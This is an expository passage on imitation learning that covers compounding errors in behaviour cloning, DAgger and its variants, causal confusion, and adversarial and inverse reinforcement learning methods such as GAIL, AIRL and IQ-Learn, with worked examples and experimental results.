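Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own trajectories. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be its error rate at step $t$. Until its first mistake, the learner moves through the same states as the expert. The probability of a mistake by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$, and after a mistake the learner may pay up to 1 more per step than the expert. Therefore

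$$J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t)\;\le\;\varepsilon H^2.$$

In ordinary supervised learning, one would expect $\varepsilon H$ mistakes in $H$ predictions. On the road-and-ditch task with $H=100$, take a policy that drifts with probability 1% at each step on the road. It is in the ditch at step $t$ with probability $1-0.99^{t-1}$, so its expected cost is

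$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{t-1}\big)\approx 36.6.$$

If the learner got back to the road after one step in the ditch, the expected cost would be about 1. The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. With a 0.01% chance of drifting at each step, the expected cost is 0.49 over 100 steps and 1.98 over 200, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the cost.

Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task on which the gap grows in proportion to $\varepsilon H^2$, so no better bound in terms of $\varepsilon$ and $H$ can hold for every task. However, the bound takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 result that training with log loss removes much of the penalty for long horizons when the learner's model class contains the expert's policy.

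Also in 2010, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, analysed cloning for experts who may act at random. Earlier apprenticeship learning required a reward linear in known features and a planning subroutine, and they wanted to avoid both. Their learner trains one classifier for each time step. If every classifier has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, the performance gap is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2R_{\max}$. For an expert who falls short of optimal by $\Delta$, they also proved a bound of $4\varepsilon H^3R_{\max}+\Delta$.

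Under the general bound, halving the gap requires cutting the error rate to a quarter, whereas for a nearly optimal expert, halving the error rate is enough. Syed and Schapire conclude that good experts are easier to imitate. For example, an optimal expert might choose at random between two equally good actions. A deterministic copy will disagree with this expert at least half the time, but it will still be optimal. The bound for nearly optimal experts has a better dependence on $\varepsilon$ but an extra factor of $H$. At $H=100$, it is smaller than the general bound only for error rates below 1 in 40,000, even if $\Delta$ is zero.

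### DAgger

If the task is changed so that steering also leads out of the ditch, the demonstrations stay the same, because the expert never goes there. A cloned policy that happens to steer in the ditch then has an expected cost of about 1, while one that happens to drift in the ditch still has an expected cost of 36.6. Both make the same predictions on every recorded state, so more demonstrations cannot show which has the lower cost.

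Ross and Bagnell's 2010 remedy was to train a separate policy for each step, using expert actions in the states that the earlier policies reach. This is impractical for long tasks, since 1,000 steps would take 1,000 policies trained in order. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced it with DAgger (dataset aggregation), which trains a single policy:

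1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the policy that does best on validation data.

The learner stays in control during step 2, and the expert's answers serve only as training labels. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, when the learner makes many mistakes and may spend its time in states a better policy would never visit. On the modified road-and-ditch task, a learner with a 1% error rate enters the ditch in about 63% of runs. The expert then labels the ditch "steer", so the next policy can learn to get out.

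The guarantee comes from online learning, in which a learner repeatedly picks a policy and then sees the loss for that round. In DAgger, the loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the error of policy $\pi$ in the states that round $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ visits. Training on all the data so far amounts to picking the policy that would have done best in all previous rounds. For strongly convex losses this strategy has no regret, like the weight updates in MWAL: over $N$ rounds, its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed policy by an amount $\gamma_N$ that tends to zero. Writing $\varepsilon_N$ for the average loss of that best fixed policy,

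$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;=\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

At least one of the policies is therefore accurate in the states that it visits itself, which cloning cannot promise.

### Recoverability

Accuracy limits the number of mistakes, but the performance gap also depends on what each mistake costs. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. A small $u$ means that the expert can recover quickly. To bound the gap, imagine that the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost by the cost of the learner's choice at that step, and adding up these changes gives

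$$J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[Q^{\pi_E}(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))-Q^{\pi_E}(s_t,\pi_E(s_t))\Big]\le uH\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own states. When steering leads out of the ditch, $u=1$. A learner that errs 1% of the time in both states has an expected cost of 0.99, and the bound is 1. In the original task, where nothing leads out, $u=99$ and the bound rises to 99. Corrections are useless there because the expert has no way to recover either.

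Combining the two arguments gives DAgger a gap of about $uH\varepsilon_N$ after roughly $uH$ rounds, if each round supplies unlimited data. With a fixed number of trajectories per round, the proof requires on the order of $u^2H^2$ rounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, stresses that the guarantee depends on the no-regret assumption and on some policy achieving a low loss in the states visited. As Bagnell (2015) puts it in *An Invitation to Imitation*, either the growing dataset becomes too hard to fit, or one of the policies imitates the teacher well. The theory does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex, but Bagnell reports that the method often works without convexity.

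### Karts, Mario and a forest

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear controller steered five times a second based on a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a person supplied the correct steering. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With cloning, the kart fell off the track three or four times per lap, according to Bagnell. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. That is far fewer rounds than the million or so that $u^2H^2$ suggests for a 1,000-step lap with $u=1$.

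In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner had only features of recent images, its last six actions and Mario's condition. Each round added 5,000 data points. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. After 20 rounds, DAgger's policy travelled an average of 2,980 units, or 3,030 when the expert took some of the actions in early rounds. Stages were about 4,250 units long, so both versions covered only about 70% of the distance.

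The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner used its guess for one letter to help predict the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5% with DAgger, compared with 82% for recognising each letter separately. Only a small part of each input depended on earlier guesses, so mistakes could not compound much.

Bagnell also describes a small aircraft that learned to fly through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. It had no memory, and its crashes often happened when it dodged one tree, lost sight of it, and flew sideways into it while avoiding another.

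### Pricing mistakes with AggreVaTe

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert chooses "straight ahead", which is easy to predict. A learner that counts only disagreements may therefore favour driving off the cliff.

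AggreVaTe, an alternative to DAgger, estimates the cost that follows an action. It runs the learner until a randomly chosen step, tries some action there, and lets the expert act until the end. The total cost from that step onwards is a sample of $Q^{\pi_E}$, the expert's cost-to-go. AggreVaTe adds the sample to its dataset and trains the next policy to choose actions with a low predicted cost-to-go. In a 100-step driving task where a car that drifts off the road stays in a ditch and incurs a cost of 1 at each remaining step, AggreVaTe would assign a cost of 99 to drifting at the first step and 0 to drifting at the last, while DAgger would count each as one error.

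In the limit of many rounds, the performance gap is at most $H$ times the smallest average excess cost-to-go that any policy in the learner's class achieves on the collected data. The bound needs no separate factor $u$ because the training loss already measures how much a mistake adds to the cost-to-go. But the learner must now observe costs or get estimates of them, which goes beyond the setting where costs stay hidden. Each trajectory also yields only one sample, and collecting these samples requires letting the learner try bad actions.

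The expert's cost-to-go can mislead a less capable learner. Suppose a short road runs between cliffs and a longer one is safe. If the expert can always drive the short road safely, its cost-to-go on that road is low, and AggreVaTe will send the learner that way even if no policy in the learner's class can stay on the road. Ross and Bagnell acknowledge this limitation. Their guarantee for the last policy also assumes that the distribution of visited states converges over the rounds. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* gives a simple example in which the sequence of policies diverges, and identifies a stability constant that must stay below 1 to guarantee convergence.

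### Letting the expert take over

The labels DAgger needs can be hard for people to provide. A driver who has to supply steering for a car that ignores it gets no feedback, and tends to respond late and then overcorrect. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that switching control back and forth can also make the system oscillate. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) instead lets the person decide when to take over and when to hand back control, and trains on the person's actions.

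In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues showed in *Learning from Interventions* how to learn from the expert's inaction as well. They assume that the expert tolerates the learner's behaviour while it is good enough and takes over as soon as it stops being so. Each run then supplies three kinds of label. The estimated cost of an action should be below a threshold $B$ if the action was good enough, which is assumed of those well before a takeover, and above $B$ if it came just before one. During the takeover, the expert's action should have a lower estimated cost than any alternative. The learner fits one cost-to-go function to all these constraints and adds new data after each run. The method has a no-regret guarantee like DAgger's.

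HG-DAgger uses only the labels from the takeover, so the learner learns to recover from bad situations but not to avoid them. With all three kinds of label, a simulated car and a real one learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control, or a few hundred samples. The guarantee covers only staying in the good-enough region, so the learner may remain worse than the expert. The designer also has to decide how much of the run before each takeover to label as bad.

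Other methods let the robot ask for help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests a takeover when several copies of the policy disagree or the task looks likely to fail. Later work on human takeovers did without initial demonstrations. A robot at USC could not at first put an octagonal block through the matching hole, but after four rounds of corrections it succeeded 80% of the time. Sriraman and colleagues prove that learning from interaction can be exponentially more efficient than learning from recordings when the expert's actions are noisy.

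### When more information makes the learner worse

A cloned policy can also fail by relying on the wrong part of its input. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it predicts braking very well. Suppose the driver brakes once in 200 steps, for 20 steps in a row. A policy that repeats the previous action, inferred from the light, is wrong only when braking starts and stops, so it is 99% accurate. But when that policy drives the car, it never starts to brake. If the dashboard were hidden, the policy would have to rely on the view of the road.

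De Haan and colleagues compared two learners on the mountain car, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. One received the previous action as part of its input. For the other, they replaced the previous action with noise or left it out. Both reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more data, the learner without the previous action approached the expert's performance, while the other needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the learner with the previous action predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data but scored lower when it played.

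They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where one learner received the car's recent path as input and the other did not.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The remedy is to find out which inputs the expert responds to. De Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every subset. They run a mixture of these policies, find the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. The answers show which subset best predicts the expert. If no expert is available, the learner can run the policies and compare their total rewards, though this requires a reward signal.

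On the mountain car and the hopping robot, both versions identified the right inputs. The version with expert queries scored higher than DAgger while using far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on the mountain car and tens of thousands on the robot to reach similar scores. In the Atari games, only the version that used rewards helped. The method requires inputs that separate causes from irrelevant signals. When the researchers scrambled the mountain car's inputs by rotating them, the score with expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

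Later remedies do not query the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the learner's tendency to repeat the previous action, using a method that trains only on recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use control over the system's starting state to decide which inputs to hide from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert.

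Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute the failure in these experiments to covariate shift, the same change in the distribution of states that causes errors to compound, rather than to causality. They argue that the learner could see everything that mattered, so cloning would find the right rule with enough varied data and a flexible enough model. In the braking example, the two steps in 200 where the light doesn't match the driver's action would eventually reveal that rule.

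If the analysis behind the ALICE algorithm is right, a simulator can sometimes replace the expert's corrections. When the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, cloning has a gap of at most $CuH\varepsilon$, and ALICE removes the factor $C$ using a simulator and the existing demonstrations. By the same analysis, interaction with the expert is still necessary if the expert never visits some of the learner's states and the model class cannot represent the expert's policy. In the same work, plain cloning did very well on the field's usual benchmarks, so those benchmarks are a poor test of compounding errors.

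Both groups agree that hidden causes are a problem. If the driver brakes for something that the learner's camera cannot see, even unlimited recordings may not be enough. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a test for whether cloning can still match the expert's performance in such cases, based on a diagram of which variables influence which.

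## Learning costs with neural networks, 2016 to 2021

DAgger needs an expert who can label the learner's mistakes. A learner with a simulator doesn't need such an expert, because it can try actions and keep those that bring its behaviour closer to the recordings. Feature matching worked this way by 2008, but its algorithms either called a planner in every round or solved a linear program with a variable for every state-action pair. From 2016, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley replaced the planner and the linear program with small updates to neural networks.

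### The gradient of the worst case

Ho and colleagues start from a class $\mathcal C$ of possible costs and define the learner's worst-case gap as

$$\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big].$$

If the true cost is in $\mathcal C$ and this gap is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms and MWAL also minimise this gap, each for its own class of linear costs.

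Let $c^*$ be the cost that attains the maximum for the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Changing $\theta$ slightly also changes $c^*$, but since $c^*$ is already at a maximum, its movement has no first-order effect. The expert's cost doesn't depend on $\theta$ at all. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\,\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi_\theta)=\nabla_\theta J_{c^*}(\pi_\theta),$$

which is the ordinary policy gradient for a learner whose cost is $c^*$. So the learner never has to find the best policy for $c^*$. It can take one step and then look for the new worst cost. The basic version, IM-REINFORCE, repeats three operations:

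1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Find the cost in $\mathcal C$ under which these trajectories compare worst with the demonstrations.
3. Estimate the policy gradient for that cost from the same trajectories, and take a small step.

For linear costs with weights of length at most 1, the solution to step 2 is $w=(\Phi(\pi)-\Phi_E)/\|\Phi(\pi)-\Phi_E\|_2$. In the driving task with two lanes, the expert's shares of time in the right and middle lanes are $(0.6,0.3)$. If the learner's are $(0.9,0.05)$, the worst cost has weights $(0.77,-0.64)$, which penalize time in the right lane and reward time in the middle lane. A planner given this cost would return the policy that spends the whole trip in the middle lane, whereas a gradient step moves the learner only slightly in that direction.

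Because these gradient estimates are very noisy, Ho and colleagues also adapted trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm. Their version, IM-TRPO, limits each step so that the new policy's action probabilities stay close to the old policy's, on average over the states just visited. The worst cost can change during a step, so the algorithm tracks it without new simulations by reweighting the recorded actions. For example, an action the new policy would take twice as often counts double. An iteration took 8 to 9 seconds with or without this extra work.

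The method guarantees only a local minimum. The worst-case gap is convex in the occupancy measure, which is why LPAL's linear program finds the best solution overall, but it isn't convex in the weights of a neural network. Training may therefore stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better, and there is no proven limit on how much better. The learner can detect this problem by estimating $\delta_{\mathcal C}$, which doesn't require knowing the true cost.

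On grids of 64 by 64 cells, IM-REINFORCE achieved at least 98% of LPAL's performance. With 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, compared with 10 for LPAL. Ho and colleagues computed exact gradients with value iteration in these runs, so the comparison shows that local minima did little harm there but doesn't measure the effect of gradient noise.

A highway simulation was a harder test. The policy was a neural network whose input was 610 numbers, mainly simulated rangefinder readings from the last five time steps, and IM-TRPO trained it for 500 iterations of 20,000 steps each. When it imitated an aggressive human driver, the learner averaged 148 km/h, compared with the human's 158. When it imitated a tailgating driver, it spent 71.4 seconds behind other cars, compared with the human's 99.5. Ho and colleagues considered the learned driving human-like, but the learner that imitated an evasive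 driver averaged only 110 km/h, compared with the human's 150. The costs were still weighted sums of hand-designed features.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, did without the feature list and trained a neural network to compute the cost from a robot's state. They used the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory $\tau$ has probability $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}/Z$. Fitting it to $N$ demonstrations means minimising

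$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_\theta(\tau_i)+\log Z,\qquad Z=\int e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau.$$

Making the demonstrations cheap lowers the first term, while $\log Z$ rises if every other trajectory becomes cheap too. Soft value iteration can compute $Z$ for a small problem with known transitions, but not for a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects. Guided cost learning instead estimates it from $M$ trajectories drawn from a sampling distribution $q$:

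$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for how often the sampler picks each trajectory. The estimate is right on average for any sampler that covers all trajectories, but a poor sampler makes it unreliable. Suppose the driver's shorter route costs 0 and the longer one $\ln 9$, so that $Z=1+1/9\approx1.11$. If the sampler takes the shorter route on only 1% of trips, a batch of 20 trips misses it about 82% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0.11. If the sampler takes it on 90% of trips, every trip gives exactly $Z$, because $1/0.9$ and $(1/9)/0.1$ both equal $1+1/9$.

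The ideal sampler is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current cost. The learner doesn't have this policy yet, so guided cost learning improves the cost and the sampler together. In each round, the robot runs its current controller, the algorithm updates the cost using all the trajectories collected so far, and a policy step improves the controller for the new cost. The dynamics don't have to be known in advance, because the policy step fits linear models of them to the latest trajectories.

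A flexible network can fit a few demonstrations with an erratic cost, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. The first discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The second applies when the cost doesn't fall steadily during a demonstration, and it suits tasks where the robot must reach a goal.

They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in which a person guided the arm by hand. The robot placed a plate in a dish rack in every trial, while an earlier method with a fixed sampler never succeeded. With a cost function the researchers wrote by hand, the robot cracked a plate. When the task was pouring almonds into a cup, the new method succeeded in 85% of trials and the earlier one in 10%. A simpler cost without the neural network had a success rate of 0%.

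The learned costs were less dependable than the controllers. The plate cost worked for new target positions, but when the researchers used the pouring cost to train a new controller from scratch, success fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues found that for complex skills the cost tended to explain the demonstrations only locally, and noted that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost.

### GAIL

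If the user will discard the cost anyway, an algorithm may as well aim for the policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derived one, known as GAIL, by working out which policy results from running inverse reinforcement learning and then reinforcement learning on the cost it finds. They allow any cost function but subtract a convex penalty $\psi(c)$:

$$\max_c\min_\pi\;\Big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)-\mathcal H(\pi)-\psi(c)\Big],$$

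where $\mathcal H$ is causal entropy. The expression is convex in the occupancy measure $d_\pi$ and concave in $c$, so swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution unchanged. For a fixed policy, the maximum over costs is then

$$\psi^*(d_\pi-d_{\pi_E})=\max_c\Big[\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\pi(s,a)-d_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big],$$

and the resulting policy minimises $\psi^*(d_\pi-d_{\pi_E})-\mathcal H(\pi)$. In other words, the two-stage procedure brings the learner's occupancy measure towards the expert's, and the penalty determines how to measure the distance between them.

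If $\psi$ is constant, the policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Exact matching is a poor goal when there are few demonstrations, because most state-action pairs never appear in them and the learner would have to avoid all of those pairs. If $\psi$ is zero inside a class $\mathcal C$ and infinite outside it, $\psi^*$ is the worst-case gap $\delta_{\mathcal C}$. The learner can then handle large environments, but it may not imitate the expert well unless $\mathcal C$ contains a cost that explains the expert's behaviour.

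Ho and Ermon looked for a penalty that allows any negative cost and adapts to the data. They chose

$$\psi(c)=\sum_{s,a}d_{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big[-c(s,a)-\log\big(1-e^{c(s,a)}\big)\Big],$$

which is smallest when each of the expert's state-action pairs costs $\log\frac12\approx-0.69$ and grows without limit as those costs approach zero. Writing the cost as $c=\log(1-D)$, with $D$ between 0 and 1, turns the distance into

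$$\psi^*(d_\pi-d_{\pi_E})=\max_D\sum_{s,a}\Big[d_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log D(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is the training objective of a classifier, or discriminator, that estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the learner's probability, but most later papers use it for the expert's. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best discriminator, $D=d_{\pi_E}/(d_{\pi_E}+d_\pi)$. The maximum equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are the same.

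On the ten-step road-and-ditch task, suppose the learner drifts at the first step in half its runs and otherwise always steers. The expert steers on the road 10 times per run and the learner does so 5 times on average, so $D=2/3$ and the cost is $\log\frac13\approx-1.10$. Only the learner drifts or visits the ditch, so in those cases $D=0$ and the cost is 0. Steering on the road has the lower cost, so the next policy step makes it more likely.

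In each iteration, GAIL runs the policy, takes a gradient step that improves the discriminator, and then takes a TRPO step that lowers the policy's cost under $\log(1-D)$. The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier that separates its images from real ones. Researchers later applied the scheme to language models.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and with the feature-matching version of IM-TRPO. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true costs, and each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs. These scores are for simulated walking and running robots, and higher is better. They date from 2016 and are now of historical interest.

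| Robot | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
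| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

Feature matching did as well as GAIL on Hopper with four demonstrations but worse than random actions on Ant, which shows how much it depends on the features. Cloning was the best method on Reacher, a simple task with two-dimensional actions. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11, while GAIL scored −67, or −32 with a small entropy bonus. The expert scored −4.

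GAIL needed few demonstrations but a great deal of simulation. Four demonstrations of Hopper contain about 200 state-action pairs, while training took 500 iterations of 50,000 steps, or 25 million steps. Humanoid took 75 million. Ho and Ermon note that this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true costs. They did not bound the number of demonstrations or steps required, but *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since proved such a bound for a related regularised method.

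### AIRL

GAIL leaves the user with a policy but no useful reward. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs $\frac12$ for every pair they visit, so its cost no longer distinguishes one action from another. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that could train a new policy after the environment had changed. Their algorithm, AIRL, restricts the discriminator to the form

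$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the learner's own action probability and only $f$ is learned. The policy's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is a learned reward plus the usual entropy bonus. When the learner matches the expert, $D=\frac12$ implies $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. This is the expert's advantage function, which measures how good each action is relative to the value of the state.

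The advantage still favours good actions, unlike GAIL's final discriminator, but it depends on where those actions lead. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that reward shaping, which adds $\gamma F(s')-F(s)$ to the reward for any function $F$ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state. Demonstrations from one environment generally can't reveal whether a learned reward contains these terms.

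The road-and-ditch task shows the danger. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a true reward of −1 per step in the ditch, the value of the road is 0 and the value of the ditch is −10. Using these values as $F$ gives a shaped reward of −9 for drifting off the road and 0 for everything else, including every step in the ditch. The best policy is still to steer. But if the controls are swapped so that "steer" leads into the ditch, and the learner keeps the same table of rewards, it receives −9 for every step it drifts along the road and 0 for steering into the ditch and staying there.

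To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $h$ can absorb the shaping, and $g$ depends only on the state, so it cannot directly reward an action such as "steer". If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to a constant. The proof also requires that every pair of states be linked by a chain in which any two neighbouring states can be reached in one step from a common state. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse: if the true reward depends only on the state, then any learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

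"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In a small maze with a wall that moved between training and testing, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other methods had learned to favour the old path, which was now blocked. In the harder test, the researchers shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. With AIRL's state-only reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. The original GAIL policy scored −59 and did not move forward.

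This was better evidence for Ng and Russell's claim about transfer than their own experiments had provided, though training with the learned reward led to less than half the score of training with the true one. Restricting the reward also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on the action but only 892 with a state-only reward, which can't directly express a cost such as effort. Without the restriction, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well in the unchanged environments.

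### IQ-Learn

GAIL and AIRL both train a policy and a discriminator against each other, which can be unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced the pair with a single function $Q(s,a)$, which determines both a policy and a reward:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big].$$

The last equation is soft value iteration solved for the reward. Going from a reward to $Q$ requires planning, but going from $Q$ to a reward takes only a subtraction, and $\pi_Q$ is automatically the soft-optimal policy for $r_Q$. The best total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve under $r_Q$ is the average of $V$ at the start. Min-max IRL therefore becomes

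$$\max_Q\;\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\phi\big(r_Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]-\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)\big],$$

where $\phi(x)=x-x^2/(4\alpha)$ is one choice that discourages large rewards. This removes the inner loop that searches for the best policy for each candidate reward. The objective is also concave in $Q$, so a learner that stores $Q$ as a table can't get stuck in a local maximum.

For the driver who takes the shorter route on 90% of trips, let $Q$ be 0 for that route and $-w$ for the longer one. Without the penalty on large rewards, the objective is $-0.1w-\log(1+e^{-w})$, which is highest at $w=\ln 9$. Maximum entropy IRL finds the same weight, but this objective can be maximized without running a planner.

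When actions are continuous, the sum over actions in $V$ is hard to compute, so a separate network has to approximate $\pi_Q$, and training again alternates between two networks. For any fixed $Q$, however, the policy network has a definite target, and each update towards it also improves the objective. The online version still has to act in the environment to collect transitions. An offline version uses only the expert's recorded transitions, and it reached expert performance on one simple control task with a single demonstration.

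On simulated robots with one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. On Hopper, GAIL scored 3,253, fairly close to the expert's 3,533. With 20 demonstrations of Atari games, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout after about 300,000 steps, while GAIL's scores were still near random after a million steps.

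On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But $r_Q$ contains the expected value of the next state, so it depends on the dynamics. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it can't simply be reused in a changed environment. IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards covers only the expert's data. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2023 successor, LS-IQ, that also applies the penalty to the learner's data and trains more stably.

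### Half a million agents

By 2021 researchers had proposed many variants of adversarial imitation but rarely compared them under the same conditions. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, built one configurable program with more than 50 design choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, eight with demonstrations from trained agents and two with demonstrations from people. For each option they mainly reported the 95th percentile of performance when the other choices were made at random, which is roughly what a user could expect after trying 13 configurations.

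GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so a policy can collect more of it by making episodes last longer, for instance by keeping a robot from falling. Even if the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs $\frac12$ everywhere, the robot receives 0.69 per step, or about 690 for staying upright for 1,000 steps but only 35 for falling after 50. The alternative reward $\log D$ is always negative, so it favours ending the episode quickly. GAIL's reward did much better than the others on tasks where episodes can end early, but this advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added an "absorbing state" that represents the time after an episode ends. This suggests that much of the learning had come from the bonus for survival.

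This bonus may therefore partly explain GAIL's 2016 results on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid. It can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early and GAIL still did far better than cloning.

Other choices that papers often treat as details also had large effects. Rescaling the observations to a standard range often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Algorithms that reuse old experience needed far fewer environment steps than PPO, a successor to TRPO that mostly learns from fresh data. Orsini and colleagues found little gain from starting with a cloned policy, which Ho and Ermon had expected to speed up GAIL considerably, because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly spoiled that policy.

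Regularising the discriminator made a difference only on Humanoid and harder tasks, and general-purpose techniques such as dropout often worked as well as those designed for adversarial training. The best regulariser also depended strongly on the discriminator's learning rate, so an experiment that varies one and fixes the other can make the wrong method look better. For example, IQ-Learn's large lead over GAIL on Humanoid may be partly due to differences in how well the two methods were tuned.

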